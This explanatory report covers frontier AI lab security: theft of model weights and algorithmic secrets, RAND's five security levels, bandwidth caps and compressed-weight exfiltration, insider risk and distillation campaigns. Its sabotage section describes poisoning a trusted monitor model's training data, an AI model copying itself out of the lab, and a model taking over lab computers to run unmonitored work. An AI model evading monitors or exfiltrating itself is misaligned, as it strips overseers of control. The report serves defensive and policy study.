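# Frontier AI lab security and the demands of AGI by 2027–2030

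## What the critics say is unprotected

Frontier AI lab security means protecting the most capable AI models, and the knowledge used to build them, from theft and tampering. The frontier labs are the companies that train these models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of them expect to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, between 2027 and 2030. Critics, many of them AI safety researchers, argue that a company that expects this should be able to keep its work from a hostile state, and that none of the labs can yet do so.

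### Model weights

A large language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next in a text. It converts the text into numbers and multiplies them by a second set of numbers, called weights, through many layers. The fixed layout of these layers is called the architecture. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training runs the calculation over an enormous body of text and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next token more likely, so everything the model learns is stored in the weights.

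The model weights, *w*, are a very large file, several terabytes for some frontier models. They are mostly stored in data centres, but Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on protecting labs from states, said in the talk *Security* that some developers still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops.

A copy of that file works as well as the original, because the same *w* in the same *f* gives the same probabilities for the same text, whoever runs it. The lab still has its own file, so it may not notice the theft, and it cannot recall the copy. RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation, called the weights the "crown jewels" because they condense the data, research and, above all, computing that make a model expensive. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only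 the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may itself reveal, and enough chips to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens. Both models are now several generations old, but theft is worthwhile because running a model costs so much less than making one.

A thief who steals the model file can remove its safety training. After the main training run, a lab fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, so that it refuses requests such as help with a weapon. Fine-tuning changes only *w*, so anyone who has *w* can undo the change by fine-tuning it again on examples in which the model complies. Thiergart counted this among the more serious harms of a theft, well above the lost intellectual property. The remaining safeguards, which include filters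 that scan requests, staff who look for abuse and bans on suspicious accounts, all operate on the lab's own servers, so they don't apply to a thief's private copy.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that it is the first model OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI limited the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It enforces that limit on its own servers, so the limit would not bind anyone running the weights elsewhere. Companies already lack this control over models they publish for anyone to download, and a 2026 CBS News headline states the consequences: *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

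Criminals might want such a model for fraud or extortion, but a rival state has broader reasons. A column in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, described the American lead in AI as narrow and listed theft and sabotage among China's motives for targeting US companies' unreleased models.

### Algorithmic secrets

Besides the weights of a finished model, a lab has algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to make the next one. These include changes to the architecture that get the same result from fewer chips, and the settings that keep a huge training run from failing. They are found in code, documents and people's heads. Thiergart called them much harder to secure than weights, since a secret can be a couple of lines of code, and added that the secrets also help a saboteur choose where to strike. RAND left them out of its report, partly because they are hard to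 protect. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and far more employees need to know it than need to read the full weights. A thief who has only the secrets must still pay for chips and a training run, but can then build successors.

### When the companies expect AGI

The companies use the term AGI loosely. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses it to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he expected such a system within two to three years, which would mean between the autumn of 2028 and the autumn of 2029. His estimate had shortened during the year. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in April he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years, and in June he estimated three to five years.

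OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of Astra that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but he left users to judge whether Astra qualifies. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether he was making a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes these remarks with some amusement in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

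OpenAI's firmest date is for a narrower goal. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By its own metrics, OpenAI had just met an earlier target, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The researcher would also set its own questions. By September, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years away from building its next generation by itself.

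The narrower goal of automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of developing their successors, is the more useful marker for security. A state that stole a model capable of this could run as many copies as its chips allowed, and those copies might rediscover many of the secrets the state had failed to steal.

### The argument

The critique took its present form in January 2025, when two colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published posts a few days apart on what the labs would need to do if AGI arrived by 2027–2030. One of the posts was *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025). The critique concerns closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, because theft is not a concern when anyone can download the weights.

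Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. AGI may arrive between 2027 and 2030.
2. By then a lab's weights and algorithmic secrets must be safe from the most capable states.
3. The labs are well below that level of protection.
4. Reaching it takes years.
5. So a lab that believes its own forecast is not ready for what it expects to build.

The conclusion depends on whether the dangerous model will exist before the defences are good enough to hold it. Counting from December 2026, OpenAI's target leaves about 15 months and Hassabis's range leaves 22 to 34. The conclusion follows if state-proof security takes longer than that, but it fails if such security takes a year, even if every forecast is right.

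The forecast would be wrong if 2030 ended without AGI, and a missed target in March 2028 would count against it sooner. But a forecast that does not define AGI can hardly be proved wrong. Lee (2026) makes this complaint in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* about an investor's annual *State of AI Report*, which predicted "AGI 2027" without saying what would count. Lee contrasts it with LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP defines AGI exactly, as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost, and the panel's median date is 2050.

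That is the best-defined evidence against the companies' dates, but it is weaker than it looks. An AI system could take over AI research, which is mostly code and experiments on computers, long before it outdid leading experts at nine-tenths of all desk work. Forecasters outside the companies also have a poor recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. He found that superforecasters, the people with the best record on world events, had underestimated AI the most, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Advances that leaders promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Stretching longer forecasts by the same factor of up to three is crude, but it would put OpenAI's automated researcher between March 2028 and March 2031, and Hassabis's AGI as late as 2035. So the dates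 could well slip past 2030. The argument depends only on the possibility that AGI *may* arrive by then, and Hobbhahn asked sceptics to grant only that the chance is above 10 per cent.

If Astra is already AGI, as Brockman claims, the forecast has come true early. The argument would then depend mainly on its second step, which is to show that Astra in particular is a model no state should get hold of. That depends on what Astra can do, whatever its maker calls it.

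Labs would have little need to keep states out if a theft gained the thief little. This could happen if free models were just as good. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead in 2025 with new closed models, and how the Chinese company DeepSeek soon came close again with one that anyone could download. But the best downloadable model would have to stay nearly as good as the best model inside any lab, including unreleased ones. Thiergart answered that China would have reason to sabotage American models even if it had caught up, and that other states with strong hackers would still want to break in. A theft would also gain less if the thief were short of chips. Running one copy takes few chips, but running enough copies to staff a research programme takes a data centre, so good evidence that a rival lacked the computing power would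 count against this step of the argument.

Outsiders have trouble checking how well the labs are protected, because the labs do not publish a rating. A year without a reported theft proves little, because weights can be copied while the originals stay in place. It would refute the critics if independent attackers with something like a state's money, skill and patience tried to steal the weights and failed. The public evidence so far supports the critics. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* cited security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A lab at that level can keep out criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers.

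The claim that the work takes years is about engineering, so a lab could refute it by doing the work faster. A government might shorten the work by lending its own guarded facilities, and so might AI systems that find and repair flaws. In either case, the evidence would have to be finished defences that outsiders had tested, because a plan or a budget wouldn't show that the work had been done faster.

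In the last step, the critics accuse the labs of inconsistency but make no prediction of their own. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can accept the middle three steps without being alarmed. A lab could respond by disowning its forecast, though that would be awkward for companies that use it to raise money. It could also keep the forecast and make a binding commitment not to train the dangerous model until its defences were ready. Outsiders would need to be able to check the commitment, and it would have to hold even when a competitor was about to get there first.

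## RAND's five security levels

The *Financial Times* ratings use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. The scale grades a lab by the strongest attacker it could probably stop from stealing its model weights. Security level 1 (SL1) keeps out amateurs, and SL5 should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Several labs had by then published policies that promised stronger security for more dangerous models but lacked concrete plans, and RAND offered its levels as a rough blueprint.

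### How the scale came about

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Another six worked on information security for governments, and six more were prominent in the security industry. The rest were independent AI experts or specialists in insider threats, which come from people who misuse authorised access for themselves or for someone who has bribed, coerced or planted them.

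The researchers drew on the interviews and published cases to list 38 ways of attacking a lab's weights. They included an attack if they found a real use of it, if several experts vouched for secret uses, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

The 38 attacks fall into nine groups, four of which are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code on the lab's machines, stealing passwords, breaking the system that checks them, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a forgotten backup. A fifth group is specific to AI and includes distillation, which means questioning a model many times and training a copy on its answers. Attackers can also get data that should be out of reach, such as a key that leaks through a computer's electrical emissions. They can gain physical access to the machines, by means ranging from laptop theft to a military takeover, or come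 in through the lab's suppliers. The last group targets people, through bribes, threats and planted job candidates. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

The experts then scored how likely a single operation was to succeed at each attack against an average technology company, from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). Tricking employees with false messages scored 3 even for amateurs. Planting a job candidate scored 1 for criminal gangs, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. Each defensive measure was assigned to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the attack that the measure counters.

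These scores are rounded opinions from experts, most of whom commented on only a minority of the attacks. An attack counted as a "success" if it made any real progress towards the weights, even if it fell well short of a complete theft.

### The five attackers

RAND calls its classes of attacker operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each security level should stop the class with the same number.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
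|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100, in varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
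| OC5 | The strongest states, top-priority operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets understate what states can do. Ten million dollars for 100 people over a year is $100,000 each, which would barely cover salaries. An agency can work on that budget because it already has hacking tools and access to communications networks. For the same reason, RAND warns against using the cost of an attack from scratch to judge whether a state could carry it out. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

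Insiders are in the same class as criminal gangs because stopping either takes about the same investment, though the measures only partly overlap. An insider has far less money and skill than a gang but already has access to the lab.

### SL1 to SL3

A company meets most of SL1's requirements by using modern products sensibly. It stores the weights mainly with a commercial cloud provider, whose data centres have guards. Staff log in with a password and a second factor, and the company installs software updates within two weeks. RAND thinks SL1 stops only the least capable attackers.

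A lab at SL2 follows the industry's best practices everywhere. It stores the weights only on servers and only in encrypted form, so a lab that keeps them on laptops, as Thiergart said some developers did, does not meet SL2. Staff log in with physical security keys, which resist phishing, and an outside firm tries to break in before the lab treats the system as secure. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, who are among the biggest risks for a lab at this level.

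At SL3, the rules begin to interfere with research. Even authorised staff lose direct access to the weights. Blocking the copy command would not be enough, because someone could extract all the weights by repeatedly running a harmless-looking function that returns the weight at a given position. RAND offers three ways to work under this rule. Researchers can use functions that the security team has vetted, such as one that takes in text and returns only text. They can run any code on a server whose total output stays below about 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. Or they can work freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. The report suggests limits of 100 people for the restricted server, 50 for the isolated network and 20 for copying the weights.

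An SL3 lab also screens staff with access every six months and requires two people to approve any change to sensitive code. It pays an elite outside team to attack its systems using an employee's login. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings breaks the SL3 rules because it needs full access to the weights.

### From SL3 to SL4

An SL3 lab has to withstand an occasional unexpected attack, typically one using a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Single zero-days sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million when RAND was writing, so a criminal gang might own one or two, while a state may have dozens. China, for example, requires people who discover such flaws to tell the government before they tell the manufacturer. The experts judged eight of the 38 attacks out of reach for criminals but feasible for states.

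An attacker with 50 zero-days can defeat both the access controls and the software that monitors them. SL4 therefore moves the crucial protections into hardware. Each copy of the weights sits in a physically separate set-up, which may be one machine or a whole data centre. The cables leading out can carry only a limited amount of data, and the suggested limit is about 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. This limit covers every connection, whereas SL3 capped only some kinds of access. Requests reach the model through simple chips that cannot run arbitrary code.

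Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except within a sealed-off part of the processor. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, but it was not ready for routine use on AI chips in 2024, so SL4 requires it only when available.

Staff also give up more convenience. Nobody may bring a phone near the machines, and even two people together need further approval to reach them. Changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder with several employees' accounts cannot propose and approve one overnight. The lab vets its investors, expands its security team from about two dozen people to about 100, and gives that team a veto over product decisions.

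SL4 also doubles the number of independent layers of defence, from two to four, and SL5 doubles it again, to eight. Each layer must hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker had an even chance of defeating each layer, two layers would let through one attack in four, four layers one in 16, and eight one in 256. Real layers are rarely so independent, since one bribed administrator or one flawed chip may defeat several at once.

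*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes moving from SL3 to SL4 mainly by slowing attackers down, so that copying the weights undetected takes days or years instead of minutes or hours.

### From SL4 to SL5

The OC5 attacker has up to 100 times the budget of OC4 and knows unpublished methods. RAND would isolate the weights almost completely to protect them from this attacker. During training and most research, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, behind armed guards, and nobody works there alone. At most 50 gigabytes a month may leave by any route, including discs that staff carry out, and several people must approve each removal. Inspectors check every device about once a week for drill holes and swapped cables. The lab writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source. If the system fails, the lab leaves it down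 rather than plug in an outside device for a quick repair.

Isolated networks still leak. One expert told RAND that unintended contact with the outside happened about 300 times a year on classified government networks.

Full isolation is also impractical for a model in everyday use, because customers and staff need access to it. For such models, the report called for a device that would hold the weights, answer prompts and allow limited fine-tuning, but have no means of releasing the weights. No such device existed. It would be an AI version of the hardware security modules in which the organisations that vouch for websites' identities keep their secret keys. These modules are sealed boxes that use a key on request but never release it.

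A secret key is small enough to fit in one box, but a frontier model is spread over many chips that constantly exchange data. The report left open how such boxes would stay synchronized during training, how a lab would copy the weights into new boxes when demand rose, and how to stop someone from working out the weights from the training signals that the boxes must send and receive.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Some of the gaps remain. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) noted that makers of commercial AI chips still did not claim that their chips could withstand physical attacks.

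### What a level promises

RAND defines SL5 more tentatively than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, but one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the operations it faces.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop everyone, including the strongest states. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

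The critics' argument holds only if SL3 measures are too weak and stronger ones would be enough. If SL3 is enough, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are at or just below that level, have little left to do, and the critics are wrong that the work takes years. If no measures are enough, no lab can safely hold a model that must be kept from states, and the only remedy is not to build it.

The optimists have the harder case to make. States have penetrated organisations that took security very seriously, including American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, where a mechanic reportedly carried the malicious code in on a USB device. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the public cases understate what states can do. But the pessimists would need evidence that a state will always get in,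 and these cases show only that states often do.

A lab that claims to have reached "SL3" may mean that it can withstand the attackers RAND assigns to that level, or that it has adopted the security measures RAND lists for it. RAND defines the level by the attackers. It lists the measures as what a system would probably need at a minimum, and warns that the list is not a standard. A lab could adopt every measure and still lose its weights through one forgotten copy, or skip a measure and get the same protection another way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that aligns itself with the goals and principles of the levels but not with the concrete measures. Outsiders can check whether a company has adopted the listed measures, but a company that commits only to the goal largely decides for itself whether it has met it.

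Actual attacks would be the better test, but they get harder to stage as the levels rise. For $1 million, a lab can hire testers who imitate an OC3 attacker fairly well. No private tester can imitate an OC5 attacker, which has up to $1 billion to spend and infrastructure that a state has built over decades. Without a state's help, a lab that claims to have reached SL5 will have to rely partly on argument.

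### One attempt and many

The report gives no figure for "likely". Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) supplied one for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. It splits the scale into a weights security level (WSL) and a secrets security level (SSL) for algorithmic secrets. A lab is at WSL4, for example, if it has a 95 per cent chance of defeating one OC4 attempt to steal its weights in under two months. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) later extended the original framework to algorithmic secrets.

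That is stricter than the original scale, which could leave an attack out of a level if its chance of success was 20 per cent or less. But the 20 per cent applied to a single step against a weakly defended company, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Even 95 per cent wears away with repetition. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is 0.95ⁿ. For six attempts in a year, one every two months, that gives

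0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

So a lab that meets the definition exactly would still have about one chance in four of losing its weights that year. By the fourteenth attempt, a theft is more likely than not. A leading state can run far more than fourteen OC4 operations in a year, though it has many other targets. To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping all six attempts, the lab would need about a 99.1 per cent chance of stopping each one.

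The attempts may not be independent. The 95 per cent may mostly reflect uncertainty about whether the defences contain a serious flaw. In that case, every attempt would fail if there were no flaw, so the chance of a year without theft would stay closer to 95 per cent. A failed attempt may also alert the defenders, but it teaches the attacker something, and more than one state may be trying. The calculation matters most for OC4, because OC5 operations are few and can last for years.

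### How long the weights take to leave

The two-month limit makes security partly a question of bandwidth. A thief who has broken in must still get the file out, and the time this takes, in seconds, is

*T* = 8*S* / (*cR*)

Here *S* is the size of the file in bytes (a byte is eight bits), *R* is the rate in bits per second at which data can leave, and *c* is the factor by which the thief can compress the file first.

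Dean assumes the weights are 2 terabytes. Stealing them uncompressed over sixty days would require about 3 megabits per second, less than a typical high-definition film stream. If the lab caps outgoing data at 100 kilobits per second, the same theft would take about five years, and the model would be long out of date. Dean considers restricting the fast connections out of data centres to be, broadly, the main challenge of WSL3.

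A slow theft is also easier to catch. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that defenders have a fixed chance *p* of noticing the thief each day, so the thief stays hidden for *d* days with probability (1 − *p*)ᵈ. If *p* is 1 per cent, a 60-day theft succeeds about 55 per cent of the time, and a five-year theft almost never does.

A thief can shrink the file of model weights a great deal. Companies compress models too, but theirs must still run fast afterwards, whereas a thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues tested this on a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B, by replacing blocks of weights with the nearest entries in a short table, which cut storage from 16 bits per weight to about one. They then retrained the model on roughly 0.01 per cent as much text as was used in its original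 training. Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6 per cent.

A thief could compress weights by an estimated factor of 16 to 100. Under a cap of 100 kilobits per second, stealing them would then take about 116 days at 16-fold compression or 19 days at 100-fold, instead of five years. For the theft to take five years at 100-fold compression, the cap would have to be 1 kilobit per second, or about 125 characters of text per second.

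The test model was hundreds of times smaller than a 2-terabyte one. The upper end of the range also depends on how closely the compressed weights of larger models matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than a working model. However, the same measurements suggest that larger models are easier to compress. RAND had already advised labs to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, and Brown's results suggest that even those limits may be too loose.

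Tight caps interfere with commercial use. For a 2-terabyte model, the SL4 ceiling of 5 per cent a year is about 25 kilobits per second, or roughly a page of text every second. A single machine might manage at that rate, but a data centre serving millions of customers could not. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, others ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

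The SL5 allowance of 50 gigabytes a month would not by itself prevent someone from removing a model either. At that rate, removing a 2-terabyte model would take 40 months, or two and a half months after 16-fold compression, so security depends heavily on the people who approve each removal.

### Sabotage and the model as insider

RAND's five levels measure protection against theft and leave out attacks on a model's integrity, meaning secret changes to how it behaves. A lab could therefore reach SL5 and still face a catastrophe. Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent integrity attacks. The results of an experiment may be small enough to send out through a narrow channel, but training uses enormous amounts of outside data, so the incoming channel has to stay wide. An attacker could use that channel to plant examples that teach the model to misbehave in response to a chosen signal.

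If the lab distrusts its most capable model, it may use a weaker, trusted model to check its outputs. An attacker could then tamper with the weaker model's training data so that it misses certain kinds of misconduct. If the lab trusts its most capable model, it will probably monitor it less closely, so an attacker would only have to make that model untrustworthy. Either attack could be easier than getting terabytes of data out of an isolated network.

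A state usually has more to gain from theft than from sabotage, since sabotage doesn't give it a model of its own. Some defences against theft also help against sabotage. From SL3 upwards, a lab regularly compares its security software with a protected master copy, and it could extend this check to other code. But poisoned training data comes from outside the lab and has no master copy. Thiergart and colleagues, who add integrity to the aims of SL5, concede that the best available screening does not stop a sophisticated attacker.

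The model itself might also act as an insider. It already runs on the machines that hold its weights, and the lab can't vet it with a background check. Dean calls it self-exfiltration when an AI system copies itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay. The bandwidth limits work as well against the model as against a human thief, because both have to send out the same number of bits.

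They would not help against what Dean calls partial subversion, which can happen without the weights leaving the lab. A model gains control of enough of the lab's own computers to run work that nobody monitors, and the staff either do not notice or cannot regain control without shutting the machines down.

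## Why algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than weights

RAND's original security levels cover model weights, which a lab can keep in a few guarded places. Algorithmic secrets are spread across the company, and engineers who learn them still know them when they leave work each day.

### What a secret is worth

RAND's 2026 report calls these secrets algorithmic insights, meaning techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. It sorts them into three categories. Training insights change what a lab trains or how, such as through a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Post-training insights improve a finished model cheaply. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to teach it to follow instructions. Inference insights make a finished model run faster or answer better,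 for example by letting a small model draft text that the large one checks.

Among language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. On that trend, a lab whose methods are *m* months ahead of a rival's needs less computing by a factor of

2^(*m*/8)

A one-year lead gives an advantage of about 2.8 times, and a two-year lead gives 8 times. The trend combines many improvements, so it does not measure the value of any one secret.

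A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen algorithmic secret, but can then apply it to every later model. A state that had learned of RLHF before researchers published it could have made all its own models more useful. For this reason, RAND considers some secrets more valuable, in some respects, than any single model.

### One kilobyte against two terabytes

Dean defined the secrets security level (SSL) for AI 2027 as a limit on how much a lab may lose of the most useful 10 kilobytes of its sensitive information from the past month, written as plain text or code. A lab is at SSL4, for example, if it has a 95 per cent chance of keeping an OC4 attacker from stealing more than 1 kilobyte of this information.

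A kilobyte is about 1,000 characters, or a short email. Model weights of 2 terabytes are two billion times larger. (Dean puts the ratio at around a million, which his own figures do not support.) With outgoing data capped at 100 kilobits per second, stealing the uncompressed weights would take five years, but stealing a kilobyte would take less than a tenth of a second. So the limits on outgoing data that protect weights from SL3 upwards barely protect a compact secret.

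Some algorithmic secrets are too big to memorize, such as a complete training system, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. But RAND found no strong link between a secret's value and how easy it is to defend. Experts told its researchers that even the attention mechanism, the idea behind the transformer architecture used in modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

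RAND lists 44 ways to steal insights. It took 38 from its report on weights and added six:

- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding recording devices inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing secrets out of staff in seemingly innocent conversation
- getting them from former employees
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks information.

Surveillance of this kind would be only one step in stealing weights, but it may be enough on its own to steal algorithmic secrets. In 2014, for instance, MIT researchers recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of everyday objects, such as a crisp packet, vibrating as people talked.

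The lab's own AI tools add another risk. A coding assistant that can search the whole codebase may reveal code to employees who don't have permission to open it.

The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. Dean guessed in 2025 that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important secrets out of a leading American lab.

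### RAND's levels for secrets

RAND defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), based on the same five classes of attacker as before. Each level includes the measures for protecting weights at that level, plus others. A lab could reasonably aim for different levels for each, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

The main defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets among groups of staff so that nobody knows them all. RAND illustrates the need for it with an invented employee, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has a recipe that makes training much cheaper, and Chen needs to know how well it works with different data. At a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

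| Level | Main additions for secrets | What Dr Chen receives |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders | The whole recipe, which any employee can open |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with those who need to know; exit procedures for leavers | A summary, if the other team's leader agrees |
| ISL3 | Codenamed compartments that software enforces; no personal devices; monitoring of staff behaviour | A summary without the techniques, through a channel that records the transfer |
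| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; soundproof rooms; rules on travel and on reporting relationships | The same summary, with two people's approval and a hidden mark that would trace a leak to Chen |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings and suppliers; government-style vetting; no remote work; possibly housing on site | The same summary, which staff carry over by hand; Chen does not know who wrote it |

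A lab can remove nearly everyone's direct access to weights and let them work through a controlled program, but researchers have to know at least some of the algorithmic secrets. The stricter levels therefore restrict the staff themselves, including where they travel and what they post online. At ISL4, a lab also plants false information to see where it surfaces, and makes employees take holidays so that a stand-in might notice anything odd.

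These rules also slow research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas and ISL5 forbids anyone in the most sensitive compartments to work in more than one. RAND expects security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights. It compares ISL3 to what security-conscious defence contractors already do, but thinks the buildings and vetting for ISL5 could take years and might need government help.

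The levels rest on the judgement of 20 experts, whom RAND consulted around a workshop in May 2025. Nearly all worked in security, and only one was an expert in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge the threats than how the measures would affect research. The experts disagreed about soundproofing and shielding against stray radio signals. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most from intelligence backgrounds thought them essential against states. The intelligence experts probably know the attacks better, but spy agencies aren't under the pressure AI labs face to release a new product every few months.

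### How many people can keep a secret

Compartments matter because the chance of a spy grows with the number of people who know the secret. If each of *n* people has a chance *p* of being compromised, meaning that they are leaking as a spy or under pressure, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Dean starts from a rate of 0.5 per cent, which he considers close to the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. He assumes the rate peaks at 1 per cent as states take more interest. He estimates that about 1,000 people at a leading lab had broad access to its secrets, and in his scenario the lab cuts this number to 200 and then 100.

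| People with access | Expected number compromised at 0.5% | Chance of at least one at 0.5% | Chance of at least one at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 1 | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 9.6% |

At the lower rate, removing nine-tenths of the people with access still leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of those remaining is a spy. To bring that chance below 5 per cent, the lab could tell no more than ten people at the lower rate, or five at the higher rate.

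The formula assumes that each person's chance of being compromised is independent of everyone else's. But spies may come in clusters, for instance if a compromised manager hires others. At the same average rate, clustering makes a group less likely to contain any spies, but a group that does contain spies will tend to have more of them. The rate may also differ between groups. A state gains most by recruiting the people who know most, so the rate among the last 100 could be well above the company's average, though careful vetting would lower it.

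Compartments reduce the risk even if they don't keep spies out. Suppose a lab divides its 100 people and the month's 10 kilobytes into ten equal compartments, so that each person sees 1 kilobyte. At the 0.5 per cent rate, the chance of at least one spy is still 39 per cent, but one spy can now take only 1 kilobyte, which the SSL definition allows. The lab fails only if two or more compartments contain spies, which has a chance of about 8 per cent, or 25 per cent at the higher rate. Real secrets rarely divide this neatly, and the calculation covers only insiders.

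### Leaks without spies

Honest employees also leak secrets. Experts told RAND that casual conversations and conference talks were a major risk that technical controls alone could not deal with. A foreign agent can pose as a fellow researcher and steer a friendly discussion towards the useful details. AI research has a culture of openness, and the employee may not realize which details the company considers secret.

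A competitor can also hire someone who knows the secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a Chinese lab could offer such a person $100 million. Contracts and trade-secret law forbid employees to take documents or pass on secrets, but people can't unlearn which experiments worked. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that would stop staff from joining a competitor. An employer may also struggle to prove that a former employee used a remembered idea, because there is no record of a download.

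Labs also give away some information themselves. Until a few years ago they published most of their methods. The leading labs had largely stopped by 2024, but a product still reveals something about how it works. Outsiders can partly infer a model's architecture from its test results and response speed, and once a company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, competitors know that the approach works.

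### Distillation

A competitor can learn still more by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Labs do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models without permission. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as baseless the next day and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA,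 FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

In February, Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese companies held with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its later figures, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), are far higher. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12 million to DeepSeek in 14 days. It named seven companies in all, including Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies had not named. StepFun was not among the seven.

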